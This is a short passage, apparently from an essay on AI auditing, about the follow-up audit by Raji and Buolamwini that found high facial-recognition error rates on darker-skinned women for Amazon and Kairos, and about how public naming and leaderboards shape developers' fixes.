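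Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women, higher than those of all three companies that had faced bad publicity. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs the first time, so the comparison can't prove that publicity made the difference, but the three companies' large improvements within about a year are hard to explain without it. Unlike many safety leaderboards, the audit named a specific failure that anyone could understand and that the companies could fix without making their products less useful. A low rank may not be enough to get a developer to solve a harder problem, such as reducing failures without increasing refusals.
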